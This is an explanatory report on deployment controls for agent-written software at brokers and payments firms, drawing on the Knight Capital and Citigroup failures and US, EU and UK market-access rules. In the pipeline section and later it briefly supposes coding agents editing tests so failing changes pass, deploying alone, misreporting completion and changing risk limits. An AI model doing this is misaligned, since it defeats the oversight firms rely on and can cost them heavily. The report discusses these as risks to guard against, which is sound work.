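# Deployment gates for agent-written code that moves money

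## How software moves money and where coding agents come in

A deployment gate is a point in the release of software that a change cannot pass until it meets a stated condition, such as passing a set of tests or getting a named person's approval. Most companies that write software have gates. They matter more at brokers, banks and payments firms, because these firms' programs send stock exchange orders and payment instructions, and a faulty program can spend money as fast as it runs. The word "gate" also covers checks on the transactions themselves, such as a limit that stops an oversized order.

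Coding agents are AI systems that write, test and change software over many steps. Some also run commands or deploy the software. Where a firm should place gates for these agents depends on the routes that orders, payments and code changes take, and above all on the last point on each route where the firm can still refuse them.

### The path of an order

Suppose a broker's customer wants to buy 1,000 shares. The order arrives at the broker's customer interface, which checks, for instance, that the customer can pay. An order management system records the order and tracks it until it fills or lapses. The order then goes to the order router, a program that decides how to split it and where to send each piece. The router might split the 1,000-share order, called the parent order, into two child orders, sending 400 shares to one exchange and 600 to another. Each child order goes out through a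 gateway, a program that maintains the connection to an exchange and puts orders into that exchange's message format. When the exchange finds a seller, it reports the fill, and the router subtracts the filled shares from what remains of the parent order.

The broker's last chance to refuse an order is between the router and the exchange, in the gateway or just before it. After that, the broker can ask the exchange to cancel the order, but an order that meets a willing seller trades almost at once, and the trade is binding. Exchanges annul some obvious errors. Otherwise, the broker has to trade back at whatever price the market then offers. Clearing comes later and doesn't give the broker another chance to refuse. The CPMI, a committee of central banks, defines clearing as transmitting, reconciling and sometimes confirming transactions before settlement.

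US law requires a check at the same point. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted its market access rule in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Market access is the ability to send orders directly to an exchange or to an alternative trading system, a private venue that also matches orders. A broker with market access must apply its controls immediately before an order enters the venue, and is legally responsible for all trading under its identifier, including trades by customers whose orders bypass its own systems. The rule ended some brokers' practice of letting such customers trade without any checks. Exchanges also offer checks, which the SEC called useful, but it left the broker primarily responsible.

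A check's position matters because a fault can start inside the router. A check at the customer interface correctly passes one order for 1,000 shares, but it cannot stop a faulty router from then turning that order into ten thousand child orders. When Knight Capital, a US broker, lost over $460 million in 2012, it had several checks ahead of its router but no adequate ones in it, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

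### The path of a payment

A payment starts as an instruction inside the firm, such as "pay this seller $150". Authorisation is the decision to act on that instruction. Software checks that the money is owed, that the balance covers it and that the recipient's account is permitted, then releases a payment order to the firm's bank. The bank passes the order to a payment network, which settles it by moving money between banks. The steps after release depend on the network.

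FedNow is the US Federal Reserve's instant payment service. The sending bank submits a signed message. The service records the time, checks the sender and the message, and asks the recipient's bank to confirm that it will accept the payment. It then debits one bank, credits the other and notifies both. The Federal Reserve's *Operating Circular No. 8* (2022) makes settlement final when the service records those entries or sends the notice of credit, whichever comes first. After that point, nobody can reverse the payment without the recipient's consent or a legal process. The federal regulation *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (eCFR, 2022) requires the recipient's bank to pay the recipient immediately after accepting the order. Before the service opened, the Federal Reserve expected most payments to settle in a few seconds, with a cut-off at 20 seconds (*Asked and answered*, 2021).

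The payments firm's last chance to refuse an order, then, comes just before it sends the order to its bank. The bank can still refuse the order if it runs its own checks. The network is a poor backstop. Its security procedures establish who sent a message, but the Federal Reserve states that they will not detect errors in the message's content, and it reserves the right to skip most other validation checks. The network may therefore accept a correctly signed order to pay the wrong amount.

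Once a firm has sent a payment order, it can only ask for the order to be cancelled. Under New York's commercial code, a cancellation takes effect if it reaches the receiving bank early enough for the bank to act on it before accepting the order (New York State Senate, *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, 2025). After acceptance, the bank has to agree to the cancellation or the network's rules have to allow it. On a network that settles in seconds, a person can't send a cancellation fast enough to reach the bank before it accepts the order.

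Batch payments leave more time to catch mistakes. The automated clearing house (ACH) carries much of US payroll and bill payment. According to *How ACH Payments Work*, by Nacha, the body that writes the network's rules, a firm sends its payments to its bank, which combines them with other customers' payments in a file. An operator then sorts the file, and each recipient's bank posts the money. Nacha estimates that 80 per cent of ACH payments settle within one banking day. A payments firm may be what Nacha's *How ACH Works* calls a third-party sender, which transmits payments for clients that have no contract with the bank. The hours before settlement give someone a chance to notice a mistake and call the bank, but the firm itself can refuse a payment only until it releases the file.

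### The path of a code change

The programs on both paths change constantly, and each change goes through a series of stages usually called the release pipeline. A shared repository stores the source code and the history of every edit. An author proposes changes in a pull request, which others can read and comment on before the changes join the main code. The later stages vary by firm, but the order below is common.

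| Stage | What happens | What a coding agent can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | An author edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request | Read the code and its documents, write the edit, open the request |
| Automatic tests | A server runs the firm's tests on the edit | Read the failures and revise the code, or revise the tests |
| Build | A server turns source code into a package that machines can run | Repair build scripts, change which outside libraries the package includes |
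| Approval | Someone other than the author accepts or refuses the change | Answer comments, rework the edit, review another author's code |
| Live servers | A deployment tool copies the package to working machines and starts it | Run the deployment, watch the results, return to an earlier version |

Only the step in the last row moves money. Once the new package starts on a machine with a working connection to an exchange or a bank, the pipeline can no longer block it, and only the limits on each order and payment can prevent a fault from causing a loss. Two entries in the right-hand column call for caution, because an agent that may edit the tests can make a failing change pass, and one with the credentials to deploy can complete the whole route alone. A firm can also often alter a live program's behaviour by changing a configuration value, and at many firms these values do not go through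 the pipeline at all.

Stripe, a large payments company, has in-house coding agents that work unattended. According to Stripe's *Minions*, a typical run starts with a message in the company's chat system and ends with a pull request that has passed the automatic tests and awaits a human reviewer. A newsletter article, ByteByteGo's *How Stripe’s Minions Ship 1,300 PRs a Week*, gives the example of an engineer who finds five small problems in the morning and sends five messages. Five agents each start an isolated cloud machine, read the relevant documents, write code, run the checks and open a pull request. The engineer approves three, sends one back with comments and throws one away.

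InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reported that the code these agents manage supports more than $1 trillion of payments a year. That figure doesn't measure how much money the agents' changes affect, since a change can be anything from a corrected label on an internal web page to a rewritten payout routine. Still, the agents work inside a firm that moves money on a very large scale.

### Three cases

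How much an agent can do at the end of the deployment pipeline matters more than how well it writes code. In one arrangement, the agent writes the change and people deploy it. Stripe's reviewed pull requests are an example, since a person accepts each one before it can go further.

In the second case, the agent also deploys the code. It might need a person's approval for each release, or have standing permission to deploy changes that pass the tests. FINRA, which supervises US brokers under the SEC, already has a category broad enough for both cases. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a summary by FINRA executive Greg Ruppert of what member firms are exploring, describes software development agents that code, test, debug and manage infrastructure "with varying degrees of human oversight". That phrase doesn't specify whether a person must approve a finished change before it goes live, which is what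 matters for a router or a payout system.

The third case differs in kind because the agent itself decides on trades or payments while it runs. Ruppert lists trade execution agents separately, and they have their own research literature. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 studies, 80 of which covered systems that issue orders or portfolio changes and run them through historical, simulated or live markets. Whether such an agent trades well is a matter of investment judgement, outside the subject of deployment gates. But the limits at the edge of the firm still apply to it. For example, a cap on the value of open orders works the same way whether an order comes from a language model or from a router that has not changed in years.

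The cases can overlap. Some of the systems that Xia and colleagues describe rewrite their own strategy code as they run. An agent that does this deploys new software with each rewrite, so it needs the gates of the second case, whatever its owner calls it.

Coding agents don't change the paths by which software moves money, but they increase the volume and speed of code changes. The second part of Stripe's *Minions* reports that agents produced over 1,300 merged pull requests a week, up from 1,000 in the first part. That is about 260 per working day, and each needs a human reviewer. Yadav (2026), in *AI-assisted code creates new kinds of risk for payment infrastructure*, argues that payment code can now change faster than anyone can check its reliability. Neither point means that agents write worse code than people do; counts of merged changes don't measure quality. The harder problem is responsibility.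 A developer who breaks a payment system can explain their reasoning and may lose a bonus or their job, and knows this while writing the code. An agent has nothing to lose, and its many-step reasoning can be difficult to trace afterwards, as Ruppert notes. FINRA's rules still apply whatever technology a firm uses, and the market access rule requires the broker's chief executive to certify the controls every year. Particular people therefore have to be responsible for an agent's change, and a firm needs to name them before the release to avoid disputes about responsibility after a loss.

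### Two examples

Two invented firms will serve to test the controls. In both, every single order or payment looks ordinary, and the harm comes from repetition.

**Example A** is a broker with $40 million of capital that asks a coding agent to change its order router. The router can send 500 orders of $5,000 each per second, or $2.5 million a second. Suppose the change contains a fault that makes the router keep sending orders after it has filled the customer's order, and the market fills them all. Gross exposure, the value of all long and short positions added together, equals the broker's capital after 16 seconds and reaches $150 million after a minute.

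The broker's exposure is different from its loss because it can resell the shares it owns. If selling them costs 5 per cent of the position, the first 16 seconds cost $2 million, a painful loss but one the broker can survive. At the same rate, the loss wipes out the broker's capital once exposure reaches $800 million, after 320 seconds, or just over five minutes. The 5 per cent is an assumption. Thinly traded shares could cost much more to sell, while selling could cost nothing if the market moved in the broker's favour.

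These rates are modest compared with a similar case the SEC worked through in 2010, with 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In that case, a two-minute delay in noticing the fault let through 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Example A's router would send 60,000 orders worth $300 million in the same time.

**Example B** is a payments firm that sends 20,000 payouts a day averaging $150, or $3 million in total. It asks an agent to change the retry logic, the code that decides what to do when a payout gets no answer. The instruction may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the reply was lost. The Federal Reserve tells FedNow participants that receive no acknowledgement to make inquiries, and to follow its procedures before resending anything. Suppose the agent's new code instead treats no answer as a failure and sends a new instruction. If 2 per cent of replies arrive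 late, the firm pays 400 people twice, overpaying by $60,000. If the connection drops just after the whole run has gone through, the code repeats the run, which costs the firm another $3 million each time it retries.

This money is in other people's accounts, so the firm cannot undo the error by trading, as the broker can. Under New York's code, a duplicate is one of the few mistakes that can justify cancelling an order after the recipient's bank has accepted it. But that bank can recover from the recipient only what the law on mistaken payments allows, and the firm would have to pursue up to 20,000 recipients for about $150 each.

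## What went wrong at Knight Capital and Citigroup

Example A has a close precedent at Knight Capital, where on 1 August 2012 the order router kept trading for about 45 minutes on orders that it had already filled. Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Knight's failure began with a software release and Citigroup's with a typing mistake, but both firms lacked a control at one point on the path to the market while running a similar control elsewhere in the business.

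### Knight's release

Knight's router, called SMARS, accounted for 1 per cent or more of all trading in US-listed shares. The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a scheme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part from the first day, 1 August. Knight intended the new code to replace an old function called Power Peg.

The SEC found that Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left the code on the router's servers, where an order could still trigger it. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the filled shares and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. A test would have shown that it now sent child orders without end, but nobody had a reason to run a function the firm no longer used, and the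 fault stayed on live servers for seven years.

The new code also reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that determines which function the router runs. A "yes" started the new function on servers with the new code, but started Power Peg on servers with the old code. The release was therefore safe only if all eight of the router's servers received the new code.

Knight began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work. The router's group had no written procedures for releasing code, though other groups at Knight did. Installing the code in stages gave little protection, because the exchange's scheme opened only on 1 August and the servers updated early presumably had no live orders of the new kind to process before then.

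Knight had one more chance to notice the problem before the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August. At about 8:01 a.m., pre-market orders began to reach the router, and an internal system started sending emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had retired the Power Peg function nine years earlier, and the code meant to replace it was going live that day. The system sent 97 of these emails to a group of staff before the opening, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived.

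### Forty-five minutes

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth received 212 parent orders carrying the flag, ran Power Peg and began sending child orders in rapid sequence. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this to the router. The 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 397 million shares of 154 companies. That is almost 19,000 trades per order, at about 100 shares each, so no single trade was large enough to look wrong.

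The 212 orders were valid, and Knight's checks ahead of the router correctly passed them. Knight also had a price limit that stopped orders priced more than 9.5 per cent away from the best quote in the market, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening for the exchange's opening auction, as all 212 did. Knight had no check that compared the orders entering the router with the orders leaving it.

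The unwanted shares collected in an internal account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to an unfilled order. Knight had set a gross position limit of $2 million on this account but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares bought and $3.15 billion sold short (sold without owning them). The $6.65 billion total built up at an average of about $2.5 million a second, almost exactly the rate in Example A. At that average, a stop tied to the $2 million limit would have ended the failure within a second. Knight already used automatic stops in one of its trading groups, where certain strategies shut down when their losses passed a limit.

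Soon after the opening, senior staff saw on a risk monitor called PMON that the account was growing. PMON showed positions only after the trades had happened, raised no alerts and fell behind when volumes were high. It didn't display the limits, so anyone watching had to remember them. Because the account also held positions from other sources, staff couldn't quickly work out where the new ones came from.

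Knight had no procedure for when its technology staff should disconnect a faulty system. They searched for the cause while the router kept trading, and in one attempt to fix the problem they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders with the flag kept arriving and now started Power Peg on those servers too. Rollback, returning a system to an earlier version of its code, is a standard remedy for a bad release. It made matters worse here because the orders had changed along with the code, and the old version was harmless only as long as no order carried the flag.

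### The loss and the earlier warning

Knight Capital Group, the broker's parent company, sold the whole position and announced a loss of about $440 million the next day (Knight Capital Group, 2012). It later reported $457.6 million of trading losses in its third-quarter results, or $461.1 million with related costs, which is why accounts of the case differ (Knight Capital Group, 2012). The loss was about a third of the $1.4 billion of shareholders' equity that the company had reported a year earlier, but it still could not carry on alone. Within a week, investors put in $400 million for what Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* described as a 73 per cent stake. The broker in Example A might likewise need rescuing long before it lost all its capital, so five minutes is a generous estimate of how long it could survive.

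Knight had seen a smaller version of the problem ten months before. In October 2011 it used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using that data to generate price quotes. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added a line to a checklist. Nobody asked whether other systems could send wrong orders for other reasons, and the SEC criticised Knight for making changes meant only to stop the exact problem from recurring.

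A wider review had also missed the router. When the market access rule was about to take effect in 2011, Knight's compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, a method that could not reveal missing controls. When the SEC announced the settlement, Daniel Hawke, who led its market abuse unit, said firms should instead start by asking of each component "what would happen if the component malfunctions". Knight paid a penalty of $12 million, much less than its trading loss, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

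### Citigroup's basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, Citigroup's London broker had a client who wanted to sell futures on a world share index. To hedge part of the resulting exposure, a trader set out to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. One of the tools for building such a basket was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the firm's order management system. The screen had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. As the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains, each unit was worth more than $7,600, and the result was a basket of 349 orders across 13 countries with a total value of $444 billion. (The FCA is the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates markets in the UK.)

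A software default then hid the mistake. The trader checked the total in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index's last closing price. The data feed for that price was down, so the software used minus 1 as the price. The field therefore displayed minus 58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value, but the trader looked only at this one.

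At 08:56 a pop-up box showed 711 warnings in a single list, with only 18 lines visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, which the user cannot override, and the rest from soft blocks, which the user can dismiss. The *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms, counted 65 hard blocks among the 711. The most useful warning came from a soft block set at $100 million for the whole basket. It was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing price, showed only that the total could not be found. The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once, without having to scroll. A last box then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

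Several controls did work, as the FCA's figures show:

| Point on the path | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order management system cancel some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejects others because of missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls in the trading system suspend orders that have begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
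| Orders free to trade until the trader cancels them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the basket, less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion that entered the trading system. The share sold was probably this small largely because the trader had picked, for reasons unrelated to safety, an algorithm that spreads an order over the day. A faster algorithm could have sold far more in the same time.

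A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013, but nobody had extended it to London. New York's limit was $4 billion, about 69 times what the London trader meant to sell, so even a very loose limit would have been enough. London added the same limit on 13 May 2022, eleven days after the error. Another hard block prevented orders sent straight to an exchange from exceeding 95 per cent of a share's average daily trading volume, but it did not cover orders sent through Citigroup's algorithms. According to the FCA, applying it to them would also have cancelled every order in the basket.

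London did have a hard block of $2 billion on each order. The 291 orders that passed it averaged about $670 million. Citigroup later cut this limit to $250 million, which would have caught many more of them. But 349 orders just under the new limit could still add up to $87 billion, so a limit on the total is needed too.

One control in the trading system suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the limit from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for over two years. At 15 per cent, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion.

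### Alerts that reached nobody who acted

Within seconds of the basket's arrival, the trading system produced 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The staff who normally watched for them were on leave and had handed over eight minutes earlier to a desk that usually handled external clients' orders. The covering desk did not pass the alerts on. One index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sale. The covering staff answered clients' questions about the market, rang other trading desks and read the newswires to find out what was happening, but did not at first connect the fall with an order from their own firm.

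A separate team monitored all of Citigroup's electronic trading for signs of disorder, but its software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the basket had gone, and followed up four hours later when it had received no reply.

The trader found the error without help from either team. At 09:07, while checking something else, the trader looked at the desk's overall exposure. The trader expected a long position of about $1.1 billion but saw a short position of $800 million that was growing fast. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the basket at 09:10:30. The episode cost Citigroup $48 million.

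The FCA fined the London firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30 per cent discount for settling early. The FCA noted that Citigroup did not dispute the findings. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, imposed a further fine of €12,975,000. BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024) attributes this fine to missing limits and weak protection against erroneous orders. The German firm had outsourced the monitoring and management of its algorithmic trading to London. It remained responsible for both, according to the regulator's statement, reprinted in Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (2024).

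### Citigroup's faulty software changes

The Citigroup basket began with a human error. Software changes had caused earlier incidents at the firm, and although those cost little, they are a better guide to what a coding agent might do.

In January 2021 the business asked its technology team to switch off some checks in the order router because another system already made the same checks upstream. A bug in the change also switched off the router's control against duplicate orders, along with its checks on price and volume. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that nobody noticed for four months. In May 2021 a client sent an ordinary order for one company's shares, and the router started generating about 600 orders a second. The exchange spotted the problem before Citigroup did. By the time Citigroup's staff had cancelled the parent order by hand, the router had produced 1,066,493 child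 orders. The firm's monitoring relied on notifications from the control that the bug had disabled, so it produced no alerts and looked the same as it would have if the control were working and had nothing to report.

Another change, in November 2020, was supposed to make the system respect clients' price limits. It also applied limits to baskets that Citigroup traded for itself, and nobody had told the traders. One trader dismissed a warning about this because such warnings were common, and realized something was wrong only when the orders took unusually long to fill. The firm suffered a minor loss.

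Traders could change settings without a software release. Between January 2020 and February 2021, they changed the maximum trade size in a price-quoting system about 985 times, including 31 increases, without the approval that the firm's policy required. They did not know they needed it.

Citigroup also had warnings. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate, and that erroneous orders could result. The same month, the Prudential Regulation Authority wrote to firms about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. Citigroup drew up 59 remedial actions in response and was still working through its programme when the basket error happened. The regulator also found that Citigroup tested its controls one system at a time and never followed an order through all of them. A test of the whole path could have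 checked what happens downstream after a trader dismisses every soft block.

### What the errors cost

Dividing each loss by the amount of trading that caused it gives a rough idea of what an error costs to undo. Knight lost $460 million on final positions of $6.65 billion, or 6.9 per cent. Citigroup lost $48 million on sales of $1.4 billion, or 3.4 per cent. Example A assumes 5 per cent, which lies between the two. The broker in that example would use up its $40 million of capital in just under eight minutes at Citigroup's ratio and just under four at Knight's.

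Citigroup's ratio compares the loss with everything it sold, while Knight's compares it with the positions left at the end, so the two aren't quite comparable. If Knight's router both bought and sold the same stock during the 45 minutes, its trades totaled more than those final positions, and the loss was a smaller share of that total.

Market conditions also affect the loss, and they depend partly on the error itself. Knight's trades made up more than half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10 per cent. Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, reported that the losses appeared to come from selling shares back after Knight's own buying had pushed their prices up. A bigger error therefore tends to cost more per dollar, so it isn't safe to apply either percentage to a much larger or smaller error. Citigroup's sales also took place on a UK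 holiday, when there may have been fewer buyers than usual.

Finally, exchanges sometimes undo trades. In 2013, a configuration error at Goldman Sachs turned conditional options orders into live ones priced at $1, and about 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the opening. The SEC noted that the exchanges later cancelled or repriced many of those trades, so Goldman's loss depended on their decisions as well as on its own controls. Fixed rules also guided the exchanges on which of Knight's trades they could cancel. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, said these rules and the automatic halts in volatile shares had helped limit the impact, according to CMS's *SEC* (2012), a law firm's summary of her statement. A broker can't count on such help when it sets its own limits.

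### Which lessons carry over to agent-written code

Neither failure involved AI, but the lessons about limits near the market apply fully to agent-written code. If an agent had written Knight's new function, the server missed during deployment would have done the same damage, and comparing the orders entering and leaving the router would have stopped it just as well.

Knowledge of a system's past is a less certain case. To change Knight's router safely in 2012, someone had to know that the flag had an older meaning, that old code still responded to it and that the counter had moved. All of this was in the code or its history, and an agent that searched the whole repository might have found it more reliably than a busy developer. But the most important fact on 1 August was that the eighth server still ran the old version, and only a check of the live machines could reveal that. Software can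 compare eight servers in seconds, so this check is a good one to automate, provided that it doesn't just accept the deploying agent's report that it has finished.

A firm might well give an agent a task like Citigroup's change of January 2021, which was to remove some checks that duplicated others. The agent's work could pass every test if no test sent a duplicate order and confirmed that the router refused it. The error that turned a missing price into minus 1 could also go unnoticed in testing, since a program that fills a gap with a plausible number causes no visible failure. People made both mistakes, and it is unknown whether agents would make them more or less often, but the same tests catch them.

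Knight's attempted fix is a stronger warning for agents than for people, because an agent repairing a live system could try several plausible fixes in the time Knight's staff needed for one, and each could spread the problem. The safe order is to disconnect the system first and then look for the cause.

The pop-up box failed because the trader faced 711 lines and a button that dismissed them. That lesson may not apply directly to agents, which can read all 711 lines, although they may still respond wrongly. The people who review agents' changes are more like the trader, particularly at a company where they receive hundreds of changes a day. Citigroup's trader caught the error by knowing what the position should have been, and that safeguard may not carry over either. Someone who has approved an agent's change to a router may not have an expected figure in mind, and then the firm needs an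 automatic comparison to catch the error.

Knight and Citigroup show how bad a fault can be but not how often faults occur, because regulators investigate large losses and not the many releases that go well. Nobody in either case weakened a control to get a change through. The closest example is the 985 unapproved limit changes, but the traders who made them didn't know the policy. An agent with permission to edit limits could make as many changes in minutes, which is a reason to withhold that permission instead of relying on a policy document.

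### The controls that failed

The table lists controls by the stage at which a firm would apply them. The remedies follow the regulators' findings, except those in the rows on Power Peg's removal, the default price and the disabled duplicate check, which are inferences from the facts.

| Firm | Failed or absent control | Stage | What would have caught the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Unused code stayed on live servers | Code change | Removing Power Peg in 2003, when Knight stopped using it |
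| Knight | No retest after the counter moved in 2005 | Testing | A run of Power Peg to see whether it stopped when an order was full |
| Citigroup | Missing price became minus 1 | Testing | A test with the data feed switched off |
| Citigroup, 2021 | Change disabled the duplicate-order check | Testing | A deliberate duplicate order after the change, to confirm that the router refused it |
| Citigroup | Tests covered one system at a time | Testing | An oversized order followed through every system, with the soft blocks dismissed |
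| Knight | Nobody checked the installation on eight servers | Release | A second technician's check of every server |
| Knight | No check on the router's output | Order limits | A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it |
| Knight | Account and capital limits could not stop orders | Order limits | An automatic block on new orders once a limit is reached |
| Citigroup | No hard block on a basket's total value | Order limits | New York's $4 billion limit |
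| Citigroup | No hard block on share of daily volume for orders sent through algorithms | Order limits | The 95 per cent limit already in force for direct orders |
| Citigroup | Single-order limit of $2 billion was too high | Order limits | A lower limit, which would have stopped more of the orders |
| Citigroup | One click dismissed all the soft blocks | Order limits | A box that makes the trader read the warnings first |
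| Citigroup | Price-move control stayed at 15 per cent | Order limits | A review that restored 5 per cent, which would have reduced the sales |
| Knight | Nobody acted on 97 error emails | Monitoring | Treating the emails as alerts before the market opened |
| Knight | Risk monitor raised no alerts and showed no limits | Monitoring | Automatic alerts when a position passes its limit |
| Citigroup | Covering desk did not pass on 284 alerts, and a filter hid most suspensions | Monitoring | A call to the trader, whose name was attached to the orders |
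| Knight | No procedure for a faulty live system | Stopping | A clear instruction on when to disconnect the router |
| Knight | Narrow response to the loss of October 2011 | Review | Asking which other systems could send wrong orders |

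## What the rules on market access and algorithmic trading require

The SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) already required some of the controls that Knight lacked. It had applied to brokers for just over a year when Knight's router failed, and Knight became the first firm penalised under it. The rule governs orders as they leave a broker. European and UK law starts earlier, with how a firm tests and releases its trading software, so it is more useful to a firm whose coding agents change that software.

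### The US rule, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph (a) of Rule 15c3-5 contains the definitions. Paragraph (b) imposes a general duty on brokers with market access to establish, document and maintain controls and procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the financial, regulatory and operational risks of that access. Paragraphs (c) to (e) cover the specific controls, who may operate them and how often the broker must review them.

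The standard throughout is that a broker's system must be "reasonably designed" for the business it does, so a bad order that gets out does not by itself prove a breach. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which give the views of its staff and are not rules, a broker should be ready to show why it picked a limit, how the limit reduces its exposure and how it checks that the limit is still suitable.

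**Paragraph (c)(1)** covers financial risk. The broker must block orders that would exceed a preset credit threshold for each customer, or a preset capital threshold for its own trading. The SEC gives no figures, but expects the broker to look into a customer's business, finances and trading patterns, choose a threshold, record the reasons and change it when circumstances change. The broker in Example A, with $40 million of capital, might set a threshold of $20 million for its own account. Its faulty router would reach that in eight seconds, and selling the shares at a 5 per cent loss would cost the broker about $1 million. A $200 million threshold would also be preset, but the broker would struggle to defend it as appropriate for a firm of its size.

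The same paragraph requires the broker to check for erroneous orders and reject any that exceed suitable limits on price or size, individually or over a short period, or that appear to be duplicates. In Example A, every $5,000 order would pass a limit on single orders, but a limit on the total for the past few seconds would stop them.

**Paragraph (c)(2)** covers compliance with other rules. The broker must block orders that fail a legal requirement that applies before entry, such as orders for securities that it or its customer may not trade. It must also send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades and restrict its trading systems to authorised persons. The access restriction is relevant to coding agents, although its 2010 wording does not mention software that logs in by itself. On a cautious reading, the broker should decide on an agent's access to the router and record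 the decision, as it would for a new employee.

All these controls apply to every order, including the continuous price quotes of a market maker. A floor broker who takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it in person may use manual checks. Once any electronic system helps to execute the trade, the checks before entry must be automatic, so a firm cannot rely on staff watching a screen alone to check orders from a router.

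Paragraph (d) puts the controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker must be able to monitor them directly, and no one else, not even an affiliate, may adjust them during the day. The broker can use tools built by an exchange or another supplier, provided the supplier is independent of the customer whose orders the tools check. The broker must examine those tools itself, because SEC staff do not accept reliance on the supplier's assurances.

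The one exception allows a broker providing market access to hand specific regulatory controls, by written contract, to a customer that is also a registered broker. The customer must not be trading for its own account, and it must be closer to the end investor and able to apply the checks more effectively. The broker providing access may not hand over the financial controls, and it remains ultimately responsible for the controls it delegates.

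Exclusive control keeps outsiders from changing the limits, but it doesn't settle which of the broker's own staff or programs may change them. A broker that let its coding agent edit the router's thresholds might comply with paragraph (d) and still fail paragraph (b), because that arrangement would be hard to call reasonably designed. If a supplier runs the agent on the supplier's machines and the agent can alter a limit, the broker's control of that limit is arguably no longer exclusive.

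**Paragraph (e)** requires the broker to review its controls regularly and fix problems promptly. At least once a year, it must carry out a documented review under written procedures, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists faults that FINRA has found at brokers. Some firms had no inventory of the systems and limits that their annual review covered. Others had raised limits during the day without approval or had no way to ensure that temporary increases ended. Some had left whole types of order out of their price checks, much as Knight's price limit left out orders for the opening auction. The list contains no counts, so it does not show how common these faults are.

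The duty to manage operational risk is broad enough to cover testing and releasing code, but the five paragraphs don't set out steps for either, so a broker has to look elsewhere for them.

Rule 15c3-5 may change slightly. In June 2026 the SEC proposed to amend it and to abolish Rule 611, which requires trading venues to have procedures against executing an order at a worse price than another venue is displaying (*The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS*, 2026). A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026), lists the change to Rule 15c3-5 among the conforming amendments to rules that refer to Rule 611. The change probably concerns an exemption for brokers that route orders onward for an exchange so that the exchange can comply with Rule 611. These brokers need to apply only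 the checks for erroneous orders (SEC, 2010). If so, the main duties would stay the same. Gayed (2026) reported in an investment newsletter, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, that an SEC official expected the repeal in the first quarter of 2027.

The practical effect on brokers could be larger than the legal one. Morrison Foerster lists changes to routing logic among the things firms should watch, so many brokers may have to rewrite their order routers at about the same time to meet an outside deadline. Knight was also rewriting its router to meet an outside deadline in July 2012, but this time coding agents will probably write some of the code.

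### The European and UK standard

The European counterpart is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), generally known as RTS 6 (for "regulatory technical standard"). It fills in the details of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets. The UK kept the regulation after leaving the EU. It binds investment firms that engage in algorithmic trading, where a computer determines details of an order such as its timing, price or quantity.

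The definition excludes order routers that only choose the venue but includes those that also split orders, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators. Knight's router would have been included, as would the one in Example A.

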